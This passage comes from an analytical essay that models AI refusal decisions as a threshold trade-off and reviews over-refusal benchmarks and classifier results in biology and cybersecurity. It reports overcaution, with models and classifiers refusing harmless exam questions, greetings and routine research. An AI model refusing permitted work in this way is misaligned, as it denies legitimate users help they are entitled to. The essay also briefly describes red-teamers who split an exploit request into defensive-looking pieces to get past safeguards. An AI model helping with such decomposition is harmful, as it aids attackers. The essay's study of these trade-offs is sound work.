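Suppose a model gives every request a risk score and refuses those that score above a threshold θ. Harmful requests score higher on average, but some legitimate ones score higher than some harmful ones. Assume that the scores in both groups follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. Scores are measured in standard deviations, with the average legitimate request at 0 and the average harmful one at μ, so μ is the separation between the groups. This separation is called d′ in signal detection theory, the statistical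 study of decisions based on noisy evidence, and is unrelated to the starting margin d.

If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

over-refusal = 1 − Φ(θ)

harmful compliance = Φ(θ − μ)

Raising the threshold lowers over-refusal and raises harmful compliance. Plotting these two error rates for every possible threshold gives a trade-off curve. No other rule based on this score does better than a threshold, because the odds that a request is harmful rise steadily with its score.

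If the limit allows the model to fulfill at most 1 percent of harmful requests, the threshold has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average harmful request.

| Separation (μ) | Threshold (θ) | Over-refusal | Price (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 5% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 25% | 12 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 63% | 14 |
| 1 | −1.33 | 91% | 6.2 |

The price is the slope of the trade-off curve. Lowering the threshold slightly changes the model's decision only on requests that score right at the threshold. The number of legitimate requests lost per harmful one stopped is therefore the ratio of legitimate to harmful requests at that score. If both groups are the same size, this ratio is

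λ = e^(μ²/2 − μθ)

This is the multiplier from the earlier sections, with the share of legitimate requests answered as the reward and the share of harmful requests fulfilled as the cost. The multiplier is lower at a separation of 1 than at 2 only because the model already refuses nearly everything at 1, so stricter refusal can block few additional legitimate requests.

Real traffic is mostly legitimate, which greatly increases the number of legitimate requests refused for each additional harmful one stopped. If 99 in 100 requests are legitimate and the separation is 3, stopping one more harmful request means refusing nearly 1,200 more legitimate ones.

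### A stricter harm limit

A policy that refuses everything has a slack of τ and answers no legitimate requests, so the general ceiling on the price is the share of legitimate requests that the best threshold answers, divided by τ. For a separation of 3:

| Harm limit (τ) | Over-refusal | Price (λ) | Ceiling on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 25% | 12 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 54% | 118 | 464 |
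| 0.01% | 76% | 778 | 2,360 |

The cost of staying safe remains below the ceiling but rises quickly as the limit gets stricter. In the last section's formula for tilting a language model, the harm score identified every harmful response with certainty, and making the limit ten times stricter added only a fixed amount to the cost. With overlapping requests, the last harmful ones left to refuse look like typical legitimate ones, so the model has to refuse many legitimate requests too.

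### Limits on both errors

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest* that a policy that refuses everything is useless. Such a policy also has no margin left once over-refusal is limited too. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) already applies such a limit, treating a refusal method as unfit for deployment if it makes a model refuse more than 10 percent of benign prompts.

Suppose both errors have a limit of 5 percent. The threshold that leaves the most slack on both limits at once is halfway between the two averages, where each error rate is Φ(−μ/2). The Slater margin is therefore

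ρ = 0.05 − Φ(−μ/2)

| Separation (μ) | Each error at the halfway point | Best common slack (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.7 points |
| 3.29 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 6.7% | −1.7 points |
| 2 | 15.9% | −10.9 points |

At a separation of 3, the harm limit requires a threshold of at most 1.36 and the over-refusal limit requires one of at least 1.64, so no threshold meets both limits. Choosing between thresholds at random doesn't help, because a mixture of two points on the curve is never better than the curve.

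When the separation is just above 3.29, both limits can be met, but with hardly any slack. If the developer is also maximizing something else, such as a quality score between 0 and 1, tightening either limit can lower the best achievable score. The rates of loss for the two limits can add up to as much as 1/ρ, which is 23 at a separation of 5, 37 at 4 and 184 at 3.4.

Unequal limits work the same way. If harmful compliance is limited to 1 percent and over-refusal to 10 percent, the separation must be at least 3.61. At a separation of 4, a policy can stay at most about 0.6 percentage points below both limits. Even perfect separation could not raise this common slack above 1 point, because the harmful compliance rate cannot fall below zero.

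### What carries over from constrained learning

The slope, the upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier and the Slater margin apply exactly to this model of refusal, because their derivations assume only that both errors are averages and that the developer can mix policies.

Having only a limited number of test prompts also forces a developer to set a stricter refusal threshold. Suppose a developer has 600 harmful test prompts and wants to be 95 percent sure that harmful compliance is below 1 percent. The model may then fulfill at most one of the 600. At a separation of 3, a threshold that lets through one in 600 harmful prompts on average has an over-refusal rate of 47 percent. If the developer knew the true compliance rate and could aim for exactly 1 percent, the over-refusal rate would be 25 percent.

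The bounds on regret and sample size apply here only by analogy, because a deployed model's refusals may not come from an algorithm that estimates rewards and costs. Most of those theorems also assume that each action's average cost stays fixed, but people reword harmful requests until one gets through, which changes the distribution of scores.

The normal distributions are also an assumption, and the exact percentages depend on it. Limiting the model to two options is another assumption. A model can also answer a dangerous question in a harmless way, for example by explaining how to get help, which avoids both errors.

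### Tests for both kinds of error

XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) write in *OR-Bench* that XSTest had become too easy for the best models. They had a language model write harmful prompts and reword them into harmless ones, then used three other models to filter out those that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 borderline prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts.

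In an illustrative calculation, Cui and colleagues estimate that 1.8 percent of the prompts the filter passes as harmless could still be harmful. A model that made no mistakes might therefore refuse one or two percent of these prompts, so an over-refusal rate close to zero is not necessarily a good sign.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used XSTest and a set of harmful requests called HarmBench to estimate the separation for 13 models. Each pair of error rates corresponds to one separation:

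μ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of legitimate requests refused)

where z is the inverse of Φ. The estimates range from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra. In the threshold model, a limit of 1 percent on harmful compliance would mean an over-refusal rate of about 91 percent at the low end of this range and 4 percent at the high end.

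These figures are rough. The three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to rank them reliably. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only explicit refusals, so answering a harmful request with a safe alternative counted as a miss. XSTest's safe prompts are designed to resemble unsafe ones, so the separation between harmful and legitimate requests is probably larger in everyday use.

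### An audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas made the largest comparison of the two errors, auditing 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They collected more than 7 million responses to prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest and two datasets about demographic groups. Two language models labeled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

On OR-Bench, Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26 to 40.70 percent, though their detailed results include a few lower rates, down to 0.04 percent for Mistral-7B. They find almost no correlation between the two errors (r = −0.032) and conclude from this that a model's refusal rate does not predict how it handles harmful requests.

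In the detailed OR-Bench results, only two models are on the frontier, meaning that no other model does at least as well on both error rates and better on one. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17 percent of the legitimate prompts and gave no unsafe answers to the toxic ones. Mistral-7B refused fewer legitimate prompts but gave unsafe answers to 13.79 percent of the toxic ones.

The lack of correlation doesn't mean that a developer can reduce one error without increasing the other. Differences in threshold between models push the two errors in opposite directions, while differences in separation push them in the same direction. Take four imaginary models:

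| Separation | Threshold | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 2% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 2% |

Across these models the correlation is exactly zero, yet each of them would refuse more legitimate requests if its developer lowered the threshold.

The formula for the separation shows both kinds of difference in the audit:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Implied separation | Over-refusal at 1% harmful compliance |
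|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | 0.1% |

DeepSeek-R1-7B and Llama-3-8B have fairly similar separations but very different thresholds. Airavata-7B makes both errors more often than Qwen-2.5-7B because it is much worse at telling the two groups apart. The last two columns assume that scores are normally distributed. They also make models that give safe answers to toxic prompts look better than they are, because the audit doesn't count those answers as harmful. Qwen-2.5-7B's harmful compliance rate is based on about one unsafe response.

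Airavata-7B strongly affects the overall correlation. Without it, the correlation between the two errors in the detailed OR-Bench results is about −0.4. This suggests a moderate trade-off even between models, but with so few models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

Measurement error may also hide some of the trade-off. The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). On one dataset, one judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11 percent and the other at 1.12 percent. They disagreed mostly about responses that combined a disclaimer with partial help.

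Cui and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 32 models: those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more legitimate ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They measured safety by how many toxic prompts a model refused, so answering one safely earned no credit. They also used the especially hard prompts, selected because several leading models had refused them. Both choices make differences in threshold easier to see.

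Separation can also vary by topic within a model. On one of the demographic datasets, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 percent of benign prompts overall but 16.32 percent of those that mentioned Jewish people. In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, the closely related Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. An overall limit on over-refusal can hide such differences, as can an average harm limit.

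### Moving the threshold of a single model

To isolate the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones, researchers have to change only how readily a model refuses, and the easiest way is to change its system prompt. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14 percent without it. Adding a safety system prompt to a Mistral model raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8 to 9.6 percent.

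Gupta and Tanwisuth tested this more systematically with 72 system prompts, some of which prioritized refusing unsafe requests and others giving helpful answers. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts, while the separation changed much less and in no consistent direction. For a model with a separation of 2.4, about the average in their tests, switching from the helpfulness prompts to the refusal prompts corresponds to an increase in refusals from 74 to 82 percent of unsafe requests and from 4 to 7 percent of safe ones. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving the separation.

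In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to begin each response with a marker that signals either a refusal or an answer. The probability of the refusal marker serves as a risk score, and the developer can choose how high it must be before the model refuses. Varying this threshold produced a trade-off curve for a single model, and training on borderline examples improved the curve. Many of the test questions were unanswerable rather than dangerous, so the curve does not measure only how the model handles harmful requests.

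Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, added a separate risk score to three small models. A simple classifier reads a model's internal activity and rates each prompt from 0 to 1, and a high rating replaces the model's answer with a refusal. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B on 200 harmful and 200 legitimate prompts:

| Refusal threshold | Harmful prompts refused | Legitimate prompts refused |
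|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 7% |
| 0.70 | 93% | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from its highest setting to its lowest stopped about 34 more harmful requests and blocked about 6 more legitimate ones. That loss is small compared with the gain, but the threshold controls only the refusals that the classifier adds. Another of the models, Qwen3-4B, refused about half of the legitimate prompts by itself, and changing the threshold hardly affected this.

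The classifier's scores also show that the normal model can underestimate how many harmful prompts are missed. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average scores of harmful and legitimate prompts were 4.25 standard deviations apart. At a threshold of 0.70, the classifier flagged 7 percent of the legitimate prompts and missed 3 percent of the harmful ones. If the scores had been normally distributed, it would have missed only 0.3 percent. A few harmful prompts scored much lower than a normal distribution would predict, and whether the classifier can meet a strict harm limit depends on those prompts.

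The trade-off was much worse when Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, pushed Gemma-2-9B toward refusal by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. With a light push, the model refused 95 percent of the prompts it should refuse and 25 percent of the benign ones. A stronger push raised these rates to 97 and 59 percent, so each additional correct refusal came with 17 wrong ones. An even stronger push made the model refuse practically everything. Joad and colleagues derived eleven such patterns from different kinds of refusal, and all gave a similar trade-off.

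Half of the test set consisted of prompts deliberately chosen because the unmodified model got them wrong, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The stronger push also seems to have done more than move the threshold. If only the threshold had moved and scores were normally distributed, refusing 97 percent of the harmful prompts would have meant refusing about 33 percent of the benign ones, but the model refused 59 percent. Pushing a model hard may make it worse at telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

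*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also separates skill from threshold, for the related decision of whether an action is warranted. On a test of when to use a software tool, two models had almost the same accuracy, but one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time. Further training changed how readily four models acted, with no significant change in how well they recognized when to act. The study did not cover harmful requests, but its results make it more plausible that developers can adjust a model's threshold for refusing separately from its skill at recognizing harmful requests.

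### Paraphrases that change the answer

Near the threshold, small changes in wording can decide whether a model refuses. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan measured this effect in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025). They took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections, generated five paraphrases of each, and removed those that looked harmful or had drifted too far from the original meaning. They then gave about 10,700 prompts to nine models.

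Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5 percent of the prompts. Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts the same model accepted, using a score based on differences in word meanings, predicted probabilities and the model's uncertainty. By their definition, 41 percent of Mistral 7B's refusals were seriously inconsistent with its other decisions, compared with 0.4 percent of Qwen 3 8B's. They conclude that models with the same refusal rate can differ greatly in how consistently they refuse.

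These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. A refusal counts as seriously inconsistent if it scores at least 0.75, and the average scores were 0.737 for Mistral 7B and 0.670 for Qwen 3 8B. Individual scores vary so little that a small difference in the average moves many refusals across the cutoff. The score also rises as a refused prompt and its accepted neighbors become less alike to the model, so a high score could mean there was some reason to treat them differently. The researchers detected refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", so they would have counted an apologetic answer as a refusal.

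The study shows that the uncertain zone around the threshold exists, but not how wide it is. The most direct measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which a model accepts some versions and refuses others, but Anonto and colleagues don't report it. For Mistral 7B, which refused 499 requests, that share could range from zero, if the refusals fill entire groups, to about a quarter of the 2,000 groups, if each refusal belongs to a different group.

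The width matters because variation in wording increases the overlap between the scores of harmful and legitimate requests. Suppose the separation is 3 and wording alone moves a request's score by half a standard deviation, which accounts for a quarter of the variance. If the model gave all paraphrases of a request the same score, the separation would rise to about 3.5. Over-refusal at 1 percent harmful compliance would then fall from 25 to 13 percent, even though the model would have no more information about what people intend to do with the answers.

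## Refusals of legitimate biology and cybersecurity work

Vaccine research may require some of the same methods as making a virus more dangerous, and security engineers look for the same software flaws as attackers. AI developers worry a great deal about misuse in these two fields and set some of their strictest limits there.

The limit itself causes some refusals of legitimate work, because that work really is close to harm, the overlap described in the last section. Other refusals happen because a filter reacts to words that have little to do with danger, and a better filter could avoid those without loosening the limit.

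### Routine research and hidden hazards

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* presents BioSecBench-Refusal, a set of 107 research tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks, of which 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 are fictional "red-team" scenarios that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. LatchBio ran the tasks on 16 combinations of a model and the software that gives it tools.

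The 16 combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the red-team tasks. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Random refusals would be equally common for both kinds, so most of the combinations did worse than chance at distinguishing them.

Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance is therefore −0.91, compared with almost zero in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit. In the threshold model from the last section, a correlation this strong means the systems differ mainly in how readily they refuse.

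LatchBio attributes the pattern to the wording of the tasks. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", which filters are likely to flag, while the red-team writers avoided obvious terms like these. The gap between the two refusal rates therefore comes partly from the design of the test, and the same filters would probably perform much better on openly dangerous requests. The results are good evidence that filters depend on wording, but they don't show how often this causes errors in ordinary use.

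In most of the 16 combinations, more than half of the refusals came from a filter that the provider places around the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused 4 percent.

LatchBio also asked the models to judge whether each task should be accepted, without doing it. One GPT-5.5 system then refused 60 percent of the routine tasks. The filter again accounted for 40 percentage points, but the model's own refusals had risen to 20 points. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the red-team tasks, up from 13 percent when they were asked to do the work, a difference of at most about three tasks out of 46. LatchBio suggests that reasoning may help models assess risk, and notes that the estimates are preliminary. But GPT-5.5's wrong refusals rose more than its correct ones, so being asked to judge the tasks may have only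 made the model more cautious.

### Filters tested alone

Commercial providers don't reveal which of their safeguards blocked a request, so LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six freely available filters on 33 red-team and 40 routine tasks from the same benchmark.

The most accurate of the filters, Llama Guard 4, caught 76 percent of the threats but refused 55 percent of the legitimate tasks. It classified 43 of the 73 tasks correctly, while a filter that allowed everything would have classified 40 correctly. Another filter, Shieldstral, gives each request a risk score and lets the developer choose the threshold. Threats scored lower on average (0.005) than legitimate tasks (0.072), so no threshold gives a good trade-off between blocking threats and allowing legitimate work.

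The legitimate tasks that the most filters refused all involved a well-known disease, such as malaria or Ebola. LatchBio found that Llama Guard 4 flagged legitimate research under its weapons category 34 times, but flagged real threats that way only 3 times. These refusals are detector errors. LatchBio concedes that some of the filters had little or no training for this kind of biology, so the results can't be generalized to large providers' filters.

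### Refusals by level of risk

If closeness to harm causes refusals, models should refuse riskier requests more often. Two benchmarks make this testable by sorting biology prompts by risk.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models on 542 prompts, all written by experts with doctorates. Models should refuse the 249 high-risk prompts for all users and answer the 149 dual-use prompts only for verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, though some are close to risky topics.

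Models' refusal rates on the high-risk and dual-use prompts together ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent. Most models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and even the strictest answered 75 percent. The safest models refused somewhat more harmless prompts, but mostly those close to dangerous topics, as we would expect if real closeness to harm caused the refusals.

The trade-off can also improve. While SecureBio was finishing the study, Google added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro that increased its refusals of the risky prompts by almost 30 percent without reducing the number of harmless prompts it answered.

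BioTIER's over-refusal rate doesn't include refusals of dual-use prompts, even when the person asking is a virologist whom the provider hasn't verified. BioTIER counts these refusals as correct, and dual-use prompts make up 37 percent of the prompts that models are supposed to refuse.

Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* has 47 benign, 47 borderline and 47 dual-use prompts, and each model received every prompt five times. A separate set of 75 trials used clearly dangerous prompts. The benchmark's discrimination score, Youden's J, is the share of clearly dangerous prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0 means none. These are some of the results:

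| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly dangerous refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 96% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
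| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 0.09 |

Nine models refused at least 95 percent of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their individual refusal rates for benign prompts ranged from 3 to 91 percent. A model can therefore refuse nearly all the clearly dangerous prompts in this test while refusing very few benign ones. Grok 4.20 also refused most of the dual-use prompts and still answered almost all the benign ones.

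Claude Opus 4.6 refused more often as the prompts got riskier, with rates rising from 33 to 91 to 100 percent, as expected if refusals depend on closeness to harm. GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts about as often as borderline ones. Either its safeguards respond to something other than risk, or their measure of risk differs greatly from the benchmark's.

A low J doesn't always mean poor discrimination, because the score gives both errors equal weight. In the threshold model with a separation of 3, the same detector would score 0.86 if the developer allowed 10 percent harmful compliance and 0.24 if the developer allowed 0.01 percent. Once a model refuses all the clearly dangerous prompts, further caution can't raise its score. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, with no gain on the dangerous ones. Any benefit from the added caution would be in something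 this benchmark doesn't measure, such as resistance to disguised requests.

### Exam questions and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a new set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, normally answers instead.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reported a small test that month of how often the classifiers blocked harmless exam questions. The test used the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard benchmark for language models.

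| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36 percent). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same setup, including the virology questions.

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases a chemical mixture can have at equilibrium. Neither is close to weapons development, and the model only had to reply with a letter. High-school biology had more blocks than virology, but with so few questions, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. No computer security questions were blocked, but the true rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

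In biology and chemistry, the classifiers were largely working as Anthropic intended. The company had announced that most requests related to these subjects would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being. It chose such a broad restriction because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons-related requests was enough. The write-up's description of the blocks in biology, chemistry and medicine as a misfire is therefore only partly fair.

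This is only analogous to the tightening in constrained learning, since Anthropic doesn't describe a calculation that relates the size of the margin to the uncertainty. But the analogy explains why the loss was so uneven. Mathematics and philosophy lost nothing because they were far outside the line, while the giraffe question was inside it despite being harmless.

A model's refusal rate can vary widely depending on the questions. Opus 4.8 refused none of these 120 questions, and it can't have refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts in BioTIER, but it refused 57 percent of the benign prompts in RefusalBench. None of these figures is the over-refusal rate for biology in general.

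### What the developers' own tests cover

Developers publish test results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. An average over mostly easy questions can hide refusals of harder ones, so it would help if system cards gave separate results for each. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has separate tests for ordinary and "higher-difficulty" benign requests.

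Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has only one such over-refusal test, which covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. (Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users.) The new model refused none of the benign requests when users reached it directly and 0.34 percent on Anthropic's website, compared with 0.01 and 0.59 percent for Fable 5.

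These numbers differ sharply from the 36 percent in the exam test because Anthropic ran its test without the classifiers that surround the model in normal use, and those classifiers did the blocking in the exam test. The over-refusal rate in the system card is accurate for the model alone, but it leaves out the classifiers, which are what researchers complain about.

The same report includes a harder cybersecurity test, again without the classifiers, using 61 malicious coding requests and 61 that were dual-use or benign, each run ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 percent of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4 percent of the others. If the failures on permitted requests were all refusals, the separation in the threshold model is about 3.4. Making the model refuse more readily to reduce harmful compliance from 9.7 to 1 percent would then raise over-refusal from 1.6 to about 13 percent.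 This estimate is rough because there were only 61 requests of each kind, but it suggests why a developer might want a separate classifier that is better at telling them apart.

Anthropic tested its classifiers on real coding sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

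### Launch figures and their units

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. In a session of 20 requests, a 0.26 percent chance of triggering the safeguards on each request gives a 5 percent chance of triggering them at least once.

An average over all sessions also hides differences between subjects. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 sessions are about biology. If all 30 trigger the safeguards along with 10 others, the overall rate is 4 percent, even though every biology session is affected. The launch figure and the exam results could therefore both be right.

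The fallback rate also left out a hidden safeguard. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticizes Anthropic for secretly making Fable 5 less effective at some requests about building advanced AI models. These requests caused no fallback, so users had no way to notice. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible classifier within days. Interconnects also found the biology and cybersecurity filters quite sensitive, but considered them legitimate because Anthropic told users when a filter triggered.

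OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can inconvenience legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

We can't determine the rate of over-refusal from the tenfold increase alone. In the threshold model with a separation of 3, increasing the share of harmful requests blocked from 5 to 50 percent would raise over-refusal to only about 0.1 percent, while increasing it from 9.9 to 99 percent would raise over-refusal to 25 percent. The phrase "potentially harmful activity" may also cover dual-use work that earlier safeguards deliberately allowed, in which case some of the additional blocked requests would be legitimate.

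The rates so far measure different things:

| Source | What is counted | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| LatchBio | Routine research tasks given to agents | 7–74% |
| SecureBio | Harmless biology prompts | 0–25% |
| Applied Scientific | Trials with benign biology prompts | 0–91% |
| Fable 5 exam test | Multiple-choice questions | 36% |
| Fable 5 launch | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
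| Fable 5.1 system card | Benign requests on sensitive topics, without classifiers | 0–0.34% |

The first three rows give ranges across models, and the others describe one model each. Only the launch figure reflects what people ask in practice, but it includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. All the figures may go out of date, because providers can change their filters at any time. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic revised the biology classifiers for Fable 5 and reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its tests.

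### When the requests really are the same

In cybersecurity, there is direct evidence that some harmful requests are identical to legitimate ones. Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help them attack software with publicly known flaws. They never got a complete attack from the model alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal openly.

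In ten sessions, the testers instead split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix for a flaw or an explanation of how that type of flaw works. Anthropic's rules allow such requests. In four of these sessions, the testers got a working attack, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own, so the added harm was probably small. But a filter that judged each request separately, even one that handled surface wording better, could have stopped these requests only by also refusing programmers who ask for the same things.

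Anthropic sometimes decides what to block based on who is likely to be asking. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs, and the classifiers block them too.

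How close a request is to the limit also depends on the model that answers it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 divides risky cybersecurity requests into three groups: prohibited uses, high-risk dual-use work such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and ordinary dual-use work such as looking for flaws. The model's classifiers block the first two and allow the third. Anthropic sets stricter rules for models that could add more to what attackers can already get elsewhere. The same request, made for the same purpose, can therefore be well within the limit for one model and over it for a more capable one. As models improve, more legitimate work that is close to harmful use is blocked.

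### Cautious launches and the people they affect

Anthropic said it widened its biology safeguards because it was concerned that well-funded groups might use its models for highly dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. They did better than dedicated protein models despite having no special training for the task. The same ability could help a drug company or someone designing a dangerous virus.

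The safeguards also have to withstand deliberate attacks, which none of the biology benchmarks above measure well. Participants in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets around the safeguards on many tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief test. A margin that looks excessive for ordinary users may keep a determined attacker out. Developers can also loosen a filter after launch, but they can't take back help an attacker has already received.

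Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said in Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer benign requests to fall back to Opus over time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without strict filters Fable 5 would not have been released at all. Everyone would then have used Opus in every session, instead of in about 5 percent of them.

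That argument compares the launch with the earlier baseline, and few users lost anything relative to that. A biologist whose requests went to Opus 4.8 got roughly the same help as before. Researchers tend to compare the launch with the best safe system they can imagine, and regret in constrained learning is defined by the same kind of comparison. Measured that way, people in the affected fields lost a lot, and the exam results suggest that much of the loss in biology prevented no harm.

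The fallback also made each mistaken block less harmful, because users usually got a good answer from a slightly weaker model. A rewarding baseline has the same effect in a safe bandit problem. The fallback did not work in the exam test, which ran through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so blocked questions produced an error message and no answer. According to the write-up, one such error can stop a larger job in which several agents work together.

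Some complaints concern blocks that no safety margin could justify. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) quotes a user whose Claude Code sessions switched to Opus 4.8 even when the only input was "hello!". Other users reported trouble with edits to a security specialist's résumé and with laboratory management software unrelated to research. These individual reports are clear examples of a faulty detector, but they don't show how common such errors were.

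Other complaints concern daily work. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a partner in LatchBio's benchmark, described the experience of using the most advanced AI models for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Fable 5 had not yet come out, so its launch settings can't be the only cause. The problem has also outlasted those settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, many biology and cybersecurity queries to the current version still go to less capable models.

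SecureBio raises a different objection, about how much safety these refusals provide. In its tests, a few closed models had the strongest safeguards, and even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the risky prompts. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability. If an attacker can soon get the same help from an open model, a strict filter on a closed one mainly delays the harm, while legitimate users are refused useful answers for as long as the filter stays in place. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to prepare. But once open models have caught up, keeping the same strict filter withholds those answers for very little additional safety.

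## Ways to lower the cost near the limit

A harm limit blocks fewer legitimate requests if the system is better at telling them apart from harmful ones, or if the limit leaves a wider margin. Each block is also less of a loss to the user if they get something useful instead of an answer. Developers have tried to improve all three.

### Training on matched pairs

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to improve separation within a single topic, political persuasion. They wanted the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation but keep answering other questions about politics.

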